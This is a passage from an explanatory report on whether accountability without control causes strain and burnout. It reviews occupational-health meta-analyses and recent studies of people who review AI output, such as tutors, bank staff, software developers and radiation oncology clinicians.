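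Aronsson and colleagues rated the evidence on low control as moderate, the highest grade any working condition received, because the studies agreed closely. They gave the evidence on demands a lower grade, even though the association was larger. Researchers can therefore be more confident that control has an effect than that the effect is large.

Two more recent reviews found broadly similar results, although their numbers differ. *Occupational Risk Factors for Burnout Syndrome Among Healthcare Professionals* (Amiri, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) combined 109 studies, mostly of nurses and doctors. Many of these measured job conditions and burnout at the same time, which tends to exaggerate the link. *Holistic Assessment of Factors Associated with Exhaustion, the Main Symptom of Burnout* (Shoman, Rousson and colleagues, 2022) used 65 studies that followed workers from various occupations over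 time. It reported correlations, which cannot be compared directly with odds ratios.

| Working condition | Aronsson and colleagues: exhaustion, odds ratio | Amiri and colleagues: burnout, odds ratio | Shoman and colleagues: exhaustion, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demands | 2.53 | 3.14 | 0.33 |
| Heavy workload | 4.22 | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| Low control | 1.63 | 2.39 | 0.17 |
| Low support | 1.81 | 2.04 | 0.27 (co-workers) |
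| High demands with low control | Only one study | 3.03 | – |

In Shoman and colleagues' review, lack of control had one of the weaker links with exhaustion. Its correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 percent of the differences in exhaustion between people, compared with about 14 percent for workload. The link with control also weakened with longer follow-up, while the link with demands stayed about the same. People may recover, adapt or leave, but the studies could not show which.

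The most surprising gap is in the bottom row. The combination of high demands and low control is central to Karasek's theory, yet Aronsson and colleagues found only one acceptable study of its effect on burnout and judged the evidence insufficient. Amiri and colleagues found three, and their odds ratio for the combination is no higher than the one for demands alone. This is only weak evidence that the combination adds little, because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

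*Psychosocial work exposures and health outcomes* (Niedhammer, Bertrais and Witt, 2021) surveyed 72 reviews and found only two on burnout in the general working population, neither of high quality. The evidence is better for depression. People in high-strain jobs had about 1.7 to 1.8 times the risk of depression in two of the reviews. The increase in risk was smaller for depression serious enough for hospital treatment.

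The newest review, *Work Demands, Burnout, and Withdrawal Behaviors Among Healthcare Workers*, does not fill the gap. Jorquera-Gutiérrez, Durán-Lara and Moyano-Díaz (2026) found 34 relevant studies of overload and mental workload but could combine data from only five. Their review also focuses on demands rather than control.

Authority alone will probably not prevent burnout among reviewers. A claims reviewer who gained the power to reject any decision but kept the same quota would still have the working condition most strongly linked to exhaustion in two of the three reviews. The power might even add to her work if she had to explain every rejection in writing.

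These studies are less informative about the monitor, whose predicted problem is disengagement. Cynicism is the part of burnout closest to disengagement, and Aronsson and colleagues found only four suitable studies of control and cynicism, with fewer than 1,400 participants in total. They also mention another meta-analysis in which control was more closely related to cynicism and accomplishment than to exhaustion. Although it relied largely on surveys taken at one point in time, it suggests that research on exhaustion may underestimate the effects of lacking control.

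### Does control cushion heavy demands?

Researchers have tested two versions of the model. In the additive version, demands increase strain and control reduces it, and neither effect depends on the other. In the buffering version, control also weakens the effect of demands, so it helps most where demands are heaviest. With *D* for demands, *L* for latitude and *k* for the strength of the buffering, simple versions are

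additive: strain = *D* − *L*

buffering: strain = *D* − *L* − *kDL*

If an employer gives the claims reviewer and the night-shift monitor three more points of latitude each, strain falls by 3 for both in the additive version. In the buffering version, with *k* set at an invented 0.1, it falls by 5.7 for the claims reviewer and 3.6 for the monitor. An employer who believed in buffering would therefore have a reason to give the busiest reviewers more latitude rather than lower the quota.

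The evidence favours the additive version. Margot van der Doef and Stan Maes reviewed two decades of research in 1999 and found fairly consistent evidence that people in high-strain jobs had the lowest well-being, but much less consistent evidence of buffering. Jan Häusser and colleagues found in 2010 that studies with large enough samples nearly always showed separate effects of demands and control on general well-being, but that support for buffering was weak.

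Many of those studies measured working conditions and well-being at the same time. *The Very Best of the Millennium* reviewed 45 studies that followed workers over time and judged 19 to be of good quality. Those 19 gave good evidence that working conditions affect later well-being, but only modest evidence that high demands combined with low control have a special effect.

The largest test, *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models of Job Demands* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Kim and Ryu, 2021), combined 77 samples with more than 141,000 people. Demands, control and support each had a weak to moderate relationship with strain, but the interaction between demands and control almost never had a meaningful one. The additive and multiplicative versions of the model both worked better for demands that people experience as obstacles than for those they see as challenges. For a reviewer, a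 confusing screen or contradictory instructions would probably count as an obstacle, while a difficult but interesting case might count as a challenge.

This doesn't refute Karasek's basic formula, demands minus latitude, which is itself additive. He reported only moderate evidence that the two interact in their effect on mental strain, and found that latitude went with fewer symptoms at every level of demands. He also argued that the usual statistical test, which multiplies demands by latitude, can miss other forms of interaction. But if the two effects merely add up, high-strain jobs are bad because they have two separate problems, and combining them does no extra harm.

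Some studies may have failed to find buffering because they measured control poorly. Toby Wall and colleagues tested this in 1996 with 1,451 manufacturing employees, using both the usual measure of decision latitude and a narrower measure of people's control over their tasks. They found the interaction between demands and control only with the narrower measure, probably because decision latitude includes skill and variety, which don't help someone whose machine is running too fast.

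*The Demand-Control Model* (De Jonge, Dollard and colleagues, 2000) also used more specific measures, in a study of 2,485 service workers. They included bank and insurance staff, whose work is closer to reviewing than factory work is. The study found interactions between demands and control only in particular occupational groups, so more specific measures do not reliably produce the effect.

The idea behind the narrow measure is still useful for designing review jobs. Control is most likely to protect people when it lets them deal with the specific pressure they face. A reviewer with too little time needs to be able to slow the queue, and one who cannot judge a case needs access to the file. A say in the holiday rota would raise a reviewer's score for decision latitude without helping with either problem. But because the evidence for buffering is weak, employers would be safer reducing excessive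 demands as well as increasing control.

### Where does accountability fit?

Karasek warned against measures of "responsibility" because they mix demands with latitude, which is a reason not to count reviewers' responsibility as a job demand when applying the model. A senior doctor who reports a lot of responsibility may mean that she has many patients to look after, that she can decide how to treat them, or both. The first should increase her strain and the second should reduce it. If a questionnaire combines them, the effects may cancel out and make responsibility look harmless.

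The ILO Encyclopaedia likewise describes responsibility as a combination of high demands and high latitude. That description fits the doctor well enough, but not the nurse, who has responsibility without latitude.

Parts of her situation can count as demands in the model. The ILO Encyclopaedia mentions fear of losing a job as a possible contributor, and the American survey included a question about conflicting demands, which would cover being told both to clear the queue and to check every case carefully. But of the survey's seven questions about demands, that one fitted least well with the others, which mainly measured pressure to produce more.

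Suppose two claims reviewers both score 9 for demands and 2 for latitude. One works anonymously, and her employer treats errors as faults in the system. The other has her name on every approval and has seen a colleague dismissed over one. The formula gives both an excess of 7. Whether the second reviewer is under more strain depends on how accountability itself affects people, and the model has no separate term for that effect.

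## Does being held accountable with little control cause strain?

Researchers have come close to testing this, but only in jobs without AI, such as operating machines, inspecting workplaces for safety and general office work. Most of them studied felt accountability, which is a worker's expectation of being judged, and rewarded or punished, for decisions. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of this research, points out that workers can feel accountable even if nobody evaluates them, as long as they expect that someone might, that they may have to explain themselves, and that the evaluation would have consequences.

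People can expect blame for an error even when they don't feel responsible for it. A nurse may be sure that an error was not her doing and still expect to lose her job over it. Lack of control could make people feel less accountable, just as having no choice made participants in the drone experiment feel less responsible, but they might still expect blame.

### When autonomy cancels the effect

Angela Hall, the review's first author, had already tested the role of control with other colleagues in two studies published in 2006. Both studies looked at job autonomy, the freedom people have in doing their work. In the first, people who felt more accountable reported more tension and less job satisfaction, but autonomy neutralised both effects. The second found the same pattern for job satisfaction and emotional exhaustion.

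An invented equation shows what "neutralised" means here. Let *A* be felt accountability and *C* be control, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

strain = 3 + (0.6 − 0.1*C*) × *A*

The part in brackets is the strain that each extra point of accountability adds. It is 0.4 for someone with a control score of 2, and zero for someone with a score of 6. If a hospital starts recording the name of whoever approves each recommendation, and this raises felt accountability from 3 to 8, the equation predicts that strain will rise from 4.2 to 6.2 for a nurse with a control score of 2, stay at 3 for one with a score of 6, and fall from 2.4 to 1.4 for one with a score of 8.

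This equation has the same form as the buffering version of Karasek's model, with accountability in place of job demands. If the effects of accountability and control were additive, recording names would raise every nurse's strain by the same amount, however much control she had.

The weak evidence for buffering in Karasek's model is a reason for caution. Accountability may be different, because someone who can choose how to do her job can choose a way she can defend later. But two studies by one team are not much evidence that it is.

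### Operators with one machine or two

*Double machine operation and psychological strain* (Martin and Wall, 1989) followed factory workers who operated computer-controlled drilling machines. The operators rotated between running one machine, two machines, and two machines with high responsibility for the products. Running a second machine increased strain only when responsibility for the products was high. Because the same people worked under all three arrangements, personality differences cannot easily explain the result, as they might in an ordinary survey.

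The study did not test high responsibility with only one machine, so it cannot show whether responsibility would have caused strain without the extra work. A field experiment and a survey that the same two researchers published that year suggest that the combination matters. Operators of computer-based machines were under more strain only where the job required close attention and mistakes were also expensive.

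If reviewers react in the same way, accountability may do them little harm when the queue is short but a good deal when it is long. A hospital that tested its approval procedure in a quiet month could easily conclude that the nurses were coping well.

Martin and Wall did not vary the operators' authority in any of this research, so their results are evidence about accountability combined with heavy demands. That is only part of the nurse's problem, because she also lacks the authority to take the chatbot out of use. These experiments don't show how much that adds to the strain.

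Researchers can measure responsibility separately from control. Jackson, Wall and colleagues (1993), in *New measures of job control, cognitive demand and production responsibility*, developed separate scales for control over timing, control over methods, the need to monitor, the need to solve problems, and responsibility for production. Answers from two samples of shop-floor employees fitted this five-part division. Separate scales avoid mixing demands with latitude, a problem Karasek warned about. They would suit reviewers well, because a reviewer may control how she reads a file but not how long she can spend on it.

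### Safety inspectors and burnout

Few studies of felt accountability have measured burnout as a whole. Fang and Zhang (2025) did so in *How Does Accountability Exacerbate Job Burnout in the Public Sector?*, a survey of 482 Chinese officials who supervise industrial safety, mainly in trade, mining and hazardous chemicals. Like reviewers, these officials check what other people do and answer for what goes wrong.

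After a fire and explosion killed 173 people at Tianjin Port in 2015, China tightened its rules on accountability for industrial accidents. Accidents can damage the careers of local political leaders, so they often demand that there be none. Inspectors cannot guarantee this because industrial work is unpredictable and much depends on what the companies do.

The officials who felt more accountable were far more burnt out, with a correlation of 0.81. The researchers estimated that about 42 percent of the effect came from officials seeing accountability as a threat, meaning something likely to exceed their ability to cope. Commitment to public service slightly weakened the direct link between accountability and burnout, but slightly strengthened the link between feeling threatened and burnout.

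The correlation is suspiciously high. At face value, it means that felt accountability explains about 65 percent of the differences in burnout between officials, several times the share of exhaustion that workload explained in the review by Shoman and colleagues. The officials answered all the questions in a single survey, and the questions about accountability, threat and burnout may all have measured the same general unhappiness with the job. Fang and Zhang ran statistical checks for this bias and found no serious problem, but the checks cannot rule it out.

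Fang and Zhang also argue that inspectors burn out partly because they lack the autonomy to avoid blame or to follow their own professional procedures. But they did not measure autonomy, so their data cannot show whether an official who can close a dangerous mine is less burnt out than one who can only write a report about it.

Smaller studies have found signs of strain in other professions. *The Moderating Effects of Personal Reputation on Accountability–Strain Relationships* (Laird, Perryman and colleagues, 2009) mentions secondary school teachers who felt "tensed up" under scrutiny from government authorities. It also mentions a study of anaesthetists in which accountability was one of four themes that contributed to stress.

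### Can accountability be good for people?

Accountability also has benefits. In *Dancing in Shackles*, Li and colleagues (2022) surveyed 294 Chinese employees three times, two weeks apart. They asked first about accountability, then about workload and compulsive attachment to work, and finally about performance and emotional exhaustion. Employees who felt more accountable at the start later reported both better performance and more exhaustion. An employee one standard deviation above average in felt accountability was about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in performance and about a fifth of a standard deviation above average in exhaustion.

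Some of the exhaustion seems to have come from extra work. Accountable employees felt more overloaded, with a coefficient of 0.547, and overloaded employees felt more exhausted, with a coefficient of 0.363. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.199. The paper's text reports −0.220, but the figure in its table matches this product.

This suggests one way control could protect a reviewer. Someone who fears blame will probably check each case more carefully. If she can let the queue grow, she can work more slowly, but if her quota is fixed, she has to find the extra time in her breaks or evenings. In the second case, accountability adds to her workload even though she has no more cases than before.

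The gain in performance is less certain than it looks because the employees rated themselves. Employees who were more exhausted also rated their performance considerably lower, so any improvement might fade as exhaustion builds up, but four weeks is too short to find out.

Laird and colleagues studied how reputation affects the relationship between accountability and strain. Undergraduates earning course credit passed questionnaires to full-time employees in jobs ranging from bricklayer to business owner, and 470 employees completed two surveys about six weeks apart. Among employees who thought others held them in lower regard, those who felt more accountable were tenser and less satisfied with their jobs. Among employees with a strong reputation, those who felt more accountable were less tense, more satisfied and less depressed at work.

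Laird and colleagues suggest that well-regarded people worry when nobody holds them accountable, because their good work may go unnoticed. They also argue that a good reputation brings more latitude, less monitoring and the benefit of the doubt. If so, reputation may partly stand in for control, and their result gives some indirect support to the 2006 studies. A widely trusted radiologist can overrule an AI and expect colleagues to listen to her reasons, while a temporary replacement may not get the chance to explain.

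The effect was small, though. The interaction between accountability and reputation explained at most another 2 percent of the differences in any outcome. Employees also rated their own reputations, and even someone one standard deviation below average gave themselves about 4.9 out of 7, so the survey provides little evidence about people who know that their colleagues think badly of them.

Zellars, Hochwarter and colleagues (2011), in *Accountability for others, perceived resources, and well being*, studied people who have to answer for what others do. Their position is closer to a reviewer's, although a reviewer answers for a system's output rather than for other people. In samples of 201 and 182 people, those who felt they had few resources became steadily tenser and less satisfied as this accountability increased. For people with more resources, the relationship was curved. Hall and colleagues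 describe it as U-shaped, with tension lowest at a moderate level of accountability.

A moderate amount of accountability may therefore be comfortable for people who are equipped to handle it but too much for a nurse without the file or the time to read it. An employer who based the level on its best-equipped reviewers would probably set it too high for the others.

The effect of accountability also seems to depend on other features of the job and the person. *P-E Fit as moderator of the accountability* (Lanivich, Brees and colleagues, 2010) found that accountability was associated with more satisfaction and less depressed mood among people who felt well suited to their work environment. *Accountability and satisfaction* (Wikhamn and Hall, 2014) found, in a North American and a European sample, that the link between the two depended on how supported employees felt by their organisation. *Workplace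 accountabilities* (Brees, Sikora and Ferris, 2020) found that personal traits, such as a tendency towards negative emotions, influenced how people approached accountability.

Researchers have not settled this question. *Accountability at Work* (December 2025), a study of Dutch healthcare professionals, called it unclear whether accountability affects frontline professionals positively or negatively.

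### What the questionnaires measure

Part of the disagreement may come from the survey questions. Laird and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used an eight-item scale, which Hall and colleagues say is apparently the most common. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "I often have to explain why I do certain things at work". Hall and colleagues point out that only this statement is directly about having to answer for one's conduct, and that the scale seems mainly to measure how responsible people feel.

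Three of the other statements are about the respondent's importance: whether the work group's success rests on them, whether other people's jobs depend on them, and whether their efforts matter in the grand scheme of things. A hospital director would probably agree with all three, but the nurse might disagree with them and still be certain that she will hear about any mistake, which would give her a middling score.

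Data from Laird and colleagues support this reading. Felt accountability correlated at 0.53 with a general tendency to feel positive emotions such as interest and determination, and at 0.47 with a good reputation. Its correlation with negative emotions was almost zero. A pure measure of exposure to blame would be unlikely to correlate so strongly with positive emotions. The scale probably combines exposure to blame with a sense of being important, which many people enjoy. Studies that use it therefore probably understate the strain on people who are exposed to blame without being important.

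Fang and Zhang used a different fifteen-item scale that fits a reviewer better. It covers whether others can trace work to a person, observe it and evaluate it, whether the person has to answer for it, and whether consequences follow. All of these would apply to a nurse whose name is on every approval.

What people have to answer for also matters. Hall and colleagues cite research from 1996 that linked accountability for outcomes to more stress over decisions. The alternative is to hold people accountable for how they reached a decision. The nurse can decide to open the patient's file if she has access to it, but she cannot do anything about an allergy that nobody has recorded. If she answers for what happens to the patient, she answers for some things outside her control even when conditions are good.

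### Conflicting and unclear duties

Older research explains similar strain without relying on accountability. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied role conflict, in which people face expectations they cannot all meet, and role ambiguity, in which they do not know what others expect of them. The nurse may experience both. Her manager's demands conflict with those of her professional regulator, and if nobody has told her whether she is supposed to catch the chatbot's mistakes or only to confirm that a human was present, her role is also ambiguous.

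A meta-analysis of research from 1964 to 2024 compared both problems with role overload, or having too much to do. According to HRD's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*, it combined 515 studies and found role ambiguity by far the most damaging of the three. HR Dive reports that ambiguity caused the most stress and also explained lost productivity.

This seems to contradict the burnout reviews by Aronsson and colleagues and by Shoman and colleagues, in which workload had a particularly strong link with exhaustion. The results may differ because the meta-analysis covered a broad range of effects on employees and organisations, whereas those reviews covered exhaustion. In *Psychological pathways linking job demands, emotional exhaustion, and prosocial behavior*, a 2026 study of community workers during public health emergencies, role conflict (coefficient 0.278)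 predicted exhaustion nearly as strongly as workload (0.312). The workers faced conflicts between superiors' orders, residents' demands and official procedures, much like a reviewer who answers to several forums at once.

Causation is no clearer here than in the research on felt accountability. In an earlier meta-analysis of role conflict and ambiguity, Jackson and Schuler noted that most of the studies measured everything at one point in time, which prevented clear conclusions about cause.

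Still, this research offers a rival explanation for strain among reviewers. The nurse may suffer because her instructions are vague or contradictory, and her lack of power may matter little. If so, the remedy would be different. A hospital could remove the ambiguity by writing into her job description that she answers for every error in a recommendation she approves. That would make her duties clear without making her any better able to carry them out.

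Role conflict is harder than role ambiguity to separate from a lack of control. A reviewer told both to clear the queue and to check every case can resolve the conflict herself only if she is allowed to let the queue grow or ask for help. Otherwise, someone above her has to decide which instruction takes priority. Role conflict may therefore be one way a lack of control causes strain, while role ambiguity looks more like a separate problem.

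### Do the findings apply to reviewers?

The table sets out what the main studies measured.

| Study | Accountability | Control | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's two studies of 2006 | Felt accountability | General job autonomy | Tension, dissatisfaction, exhaustion |
| Martin and Wall | Responsibility for products | Not varied | Psychological strain |
| Fang and Zhang | Felt accountability | Not measured | All three parts of burnout |
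| Li and colleagues | Felt accountability | Not measured | Exhaustion |
| Laird and colleagues | Felt accountability | Reputation instead | Tension, dissatisfaction, depressed mood |
| Zellars and colleagues | Accountability for others | Perceived resources instead | Tension, dissatisfaction |

Only the 2006 studies measured both accountability and something close to control. They measured general autonomy, which is an imperfect stand-in for power over a specific decision. A claims reviewer who chooses her own hours may score higher on autonomy than a hospital nurse with full authority to refuse a drug, although the nurse has more control over the decisions she answers for.

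Autonomy, reputation, resources, support and a good fit with the job seem to make accountability easier to bear. People who have one of these often have the others, so the apparent effect of autonomy may come from having a good job in general. Researchers would have to compare reviewers who differ in authority but have similar pay, status and support to show that control itself matters.

The evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than there are papers. Wayne Hochwarter and Gerald Ferris co-wrote the 2006 studies and the papers by Laird, Zellars and Lanivich, and Laird and colleagues used a scale that Hochwarter had developed. The findings may still be right, but a problem with a shared questionnaire would affect much of the group's work.

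In the surveys, the same people reported both their accountability and their strain, and Laird and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show which came first. Li and colleagues asked their questions at different times, which helps, but they measured exhaustion only once, so they could not tell whether it had increased. People who found accountability unbearable may also have left their jobs before the surveys, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

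Burnout is a response to chronic stress, but Li and colleagues followed people for only four weeks and Laird and colleagues for about six. The sub-postmasters in the Horizon scandal suffered severe and lasting harm, but they had been falsely accused, which is very different from working for years under the possibility of blame.

I think accountability probably adds to the strain on people who have heavy workloads and little to help them cope, since operators, office workers and inspectors all show some sign of this. Having little power over one's own decisions plausibly makes the strain worse, but the evidence for that is much weaker, and hardly anyone has tested whether it leads to burnout.

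Martin and Wall's rotation of operators could be adapted to fill this gap. An insurer could vary whether claims reviewers' names are recorded on approvals and whether they can hold doubtful cases, and rotate the reviewers through all four combinations. The quota, pay and supervisor would stay the same. If recording names increased strain only when reviewers could not hold cases, the lack of control would be the likely reason. A rotation of a few weeks would be too short to test for burnout, so the insurer would have to keep a separate group in each arrangement for a year or more.

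## What do people who review AI output report about their work?

Research on people who review AI output at work is recent and consists mostly of interviews and one-off surveys. Researchers mainly asked how reviewers check the output and how tiring they find it. Few asked what reviewers expect to happen to them after a mistake.

### Eight tutors with a manageable workload

Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides holding classes and marking exercises, the tutors had to review 159 students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

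One researcher observed twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended two workshops, after six and twelve weeks. The questionnaires covered autonomy, workload, how stimulating the task was, how competent it made the tutors feel and how far it connected them with other people. Eight people are too few for statistical tests, so the researchers relied mainly on what the tutors told them.

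The tutors had few complaints about autonomy or workload. They could develop their own way of reviewing and leave most of the conversations unread. But they found the task repetitive. Six raised this in the first workshop and all eight in the second. One said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons".

Their other main complaint was that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer wanted to be sure of the comments' quality before letting them affect students, so the team used them only once, in week nine, when it rewrote the assistant's instructions to ask for shorter explanations and hints that gave less away. One tutor mentioned noticing the difference, but in the second workshop all eight were still unsure what effect their comments were having.

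They also lacked an agreed standard for a good answer. One tutor realised that the same thing had looked like a problem in one conversation and like the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design could have solved this, because someone in charge had to decide how the assistant should behave. The tutors suffered from what earlier stress researchers called role ambiguity, even though they had little reason to fear blame.

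The researchers also changed the reviewing screen in week nine. Tutors could now filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and send messages to students. Seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher than before, and the eighth gave the same rating. The new features arrived at the same time as the change to the assistant, so it is unclear which helped. Ratings for connection with other people stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor. The researchers suspect that sharing conversations made the tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise offered.

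This case suggests that review work can be bad even when there isn't too much of it. The demand-control model predicts little strain in a job with manageable demands and plenty of freedom, and the tutors did find theirs tolerable. But they were still bored and doubted that the effort was worthwhile. Cutting the quota from five conversations to three would have saved them time, but it wouldn't have shown them whether their comments mattered.

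The tutors' high ratings for autonomy also show that an employer who asks only about autonomy could wrongly conclude that reviewers have plenty of control. The tutors could decide how to review, but they had almost no influence on what the assistant did next, and Grote and colleagues include influence in their definition of control.

The study cannot test the effect of blame, because the tutors had so little to be blamed for. They read conversations that had already taken place, and a poor comment could hardly harm anyone. The questionnaires did not cover expected blame, burnout or the wish to quit. Reviewing was also a small part of the tutors' job. A nurse who approves a chatbot's recommendations all day has more reason to fear blame and less relief from the monotony.

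### Explaining decisions they cannot change

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) is mainly about having to answer for an AI's decisions. The researchers interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five worked in places where software assigned tasks or recommended decisions to managers. All had used their system for at least three months. The interviews took place in or before 2024, when the team published the other half of the same sessions.

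The bank employees had the least control. Software approved or rejected loan applications, and the employees had to explain the result to customers without knowing the reasons for it. One employee pointed out that a rejected customer asks the person across the desk for an explanation, not the system. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations who applied for loans. The system approved one and rejected the other, and he could only say sorry.

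Two branch managers mentioned customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had not properly accounted for these circumstances, but they had few ways to add the missing context or get the decision changed.

Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". They cite another 2026 study, *Caught in the Loop*, which reported a similar mismatch among frontline supervisors in workplaces run partly by algorithms.

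The bank employees could not approve, change or reject anything, so they were not strictly reviewers. A recruiting director in the sample was closer to being one. He could go against the software's recommendation, but then he had to explain his choice to his team, whereas following the recommendation needed little explanation. Such an arrangement gives a reviewer a reason to agree with the system even if nobody threatens to punish disagreement.

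The doctors kept the final say, so their complaints were different. They wanted to know when the AI was likely to be wrong. One radiologist, for example, wanted a warning if a scan's quality might limit the AI's ability to find a bleed.

These interviews confirm that people answer for AI decisions they cannot control, and that some of them find it frustrating. The researchers did not measure strain, so the interviews do not show that this responsibility exhausts anyone. The examples of each arrangement also came mainly from one industry. Bank employees, for example, had to give customers bad news long before software made the decisions, so some of their frustration may have little to do with AI.

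Software developers have more power over what they review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used AI agents to write software. The interviews were held in July and August 2025 and took about an hour each. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Several developers felt they had little control over an agent once it was running. One used agents that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model too. When an agent went off course, this developer found that correcting it rarely worked and that it was better to stop it and start again.

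Unlike the bank employees, the developers had the authority to reject the output, and they could write the code themselves. Control also depends on understanding and predicting what the agent does, and they had more trouble with that. One developer described understanding agent-written code only superficially and spending a long time on a change as small as a font size. Every correction also meant more reviewing, because the agent might have altered something else.

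One developer read and approved every line of code because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. Others let agents work almost unchecked on prototypes, where mistakes mattered less. This suggests that people who must answer for their work and have time to check it may respond by checking more. But one developer's account is thin evidence, and the researchers did not measure felt accountability or strain.

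### Why people check less carefully

Other developers took shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the code and the agent's summary. In unfamiliar areas, some trusted the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought it looked fine, but admitted they were not qualified to judge Go code.

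That last case shows that a reviewer can spend time on every line and still be unable to check it properly. The nurse might have the same problem if her hospital gave her the full patient file but the chatbot recommended a drug she knew nothing about.

One of the two researchers who analysed the interviews saw these shortcuts as risky, while the other saw them as a way of coping. They eventually agreed that the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary, given how much code the agents produced. None of the developers they quote on this point mentions fear of blame. Developers in the study mostly gave agents small tasks, so it provides less evidence about people who have to review hours of an agent's work.

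*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people became less careful over a year, which interviews at a single point in time cannot show. It followed the introduction of an AI system in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. The system drafts treatment plans, which clinicians then review and adjust. The 42 participants were 15 doctors, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the radiation doses) and 8 administrators. The study included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

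Planning became 15 percent faster with the AI system, and the plans improved slightly. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. A doctor admitted to approving plans too quickly. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all begun to look right, even when they were not perfect.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become worse at planning by hand. The researchers asked a couple of participants to make a plan without the AI, and it took them longer than it used to. This informal exercise had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how much skill people lost. The paper also quotes two physicists who are missing from its list of participants, which is a reason for some caution about the details.

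Some of the quicker approvals may have been sensible. Even sceptical clinicians thought it reasonable to trust the AI in routine cases, and the researchers recorded no errors from the dosimetrist's shorter search. The danger is in unusual cases and in what happens when the system fails. One senior doctor ignored the AI's plan when a patient had unusual anatomy, but less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex cases.

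Reviewers who lose skill also lose control. A dosimetrist may have the same formal power to reject a plan as a year ago but be less able to tell which plans to reject, and a hospital that looked only at job descriptions would not notice the change. One physicist described always checking the AI and sometimes doubting their own judgement when it differed from the AI's output.

The participants also worried that they would keep their jobs but lose the part that had required expertise. Some doctors feared becoming "rubber stampers", and others spoke of babysitting the AI or pushing buttons. A few took precautions, such as making one plan a week without the AI. When someone suggested giving everyone time to practise, an administrator doubted that management would accept it while planning was 15 percent faster.

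One physicist asked who would be legally responsible if the AI failed. An administrator replied that anyone responsible would need the power to veto the AI without retaliation. The clinicians and administrators had thus identified the mismatch between accountability and control themselves, but Ehsan and colleagues did not measure it or use a burnout scale.

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these findings with older research on automation but report no new experiment. They describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying close attention to the requests. They also argue that supervising AI weakens the skills that supervision requires, because people get less practice at looking for evidence and thinking critically.

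Mitchell and colleagues write that developers commonly use people's feedback to train AI systems. They warn that careless approvals could therefore teach a system that its mistakes were acceptable.

Approval fatigue can lead reviewers to rubber-stamp requests even when they are neither afraid of blame nor burned out. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless requests may approve the next one out of habit. The threat of punishment might make them look more closely for a while, but it would not reduce the number of requests.

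Samir Passi co-wrote the study that interviewed developers, the radiation oncology study and the position paper, which cites the other two. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### "Botsitting" and "AI brain fry"

Two large surveys, both from companies with something to sell, give some idea of how common the burden of checking AI output is. Most respondents check output they requested themselves, and many can presumably discard it or do the task another way. That gives them more control than a reviewer whose employer assigns her a queue of output to review.

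Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 6,000 full-time office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia between December 2025 and January 2026. According to *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), respondents spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", Glean's word for the work of making AI usable. They estimated that AI saved them more time than that, about 11 hours a week.

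Review is only part of botsitting. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.2 of the 6.4 hours to supervising output, 2.3 to giving the AI background information and 1.7 to fixing its mistakes. Fixing mistakes was the most draining part. People were 40 percent more likely to report feeling worn out by AI for every additional 10 percent of their AI time they spent on fixing. A reviewer who can only approve or reject may do little fixing, so the survey could overstate how tired she would be. It could also understate her tiredness, because the workers surveyed did not have to sign off on other people's cases all day.

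Glean also reports that 50 percent of workers whose AI tools lacked context about their company felt worn out, compared with 18 percent of other workers. The difference may be real, but Glean's product supplies that context, so Glean had a commercial reason to look for the difference and to put it in the headline.

Glean's figure that 69 percent of AI users admit to "botshitting" needs even more care. Glean describes this as passing on AI work they have not checked, do not understand or could not defend, but the figure also counts people who use unapproved tools or break company policy on approved ones, and some of them may check their work thoroughly. More specific answers are easier to interpret. Forty-one percent said they sometimes delivered work they could not explain, and 12 percent said they knowingly passed on output they believed was wrong.

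Twenty-eight percent had blamed AI for mistakes they had made themselves. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone and resembles the experiment by Hohenstein and Jung, in which an AI absorbed blame that belonged to a person. Blaming AI may be easier for people who use it as they please than for people whose job is to catch its mistakes.

The second survey introduced the term "AI brain fry". Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on using AI, and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) says they worked at large companies. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their cognitive capacity. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog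 and headaches.

The question was whether this had ever happened, so a single occurrence would count. It also combined using AI with overseeing it, so a worker who had spent too long rewriting prompts would give the same answer as one who had supervised five agents.

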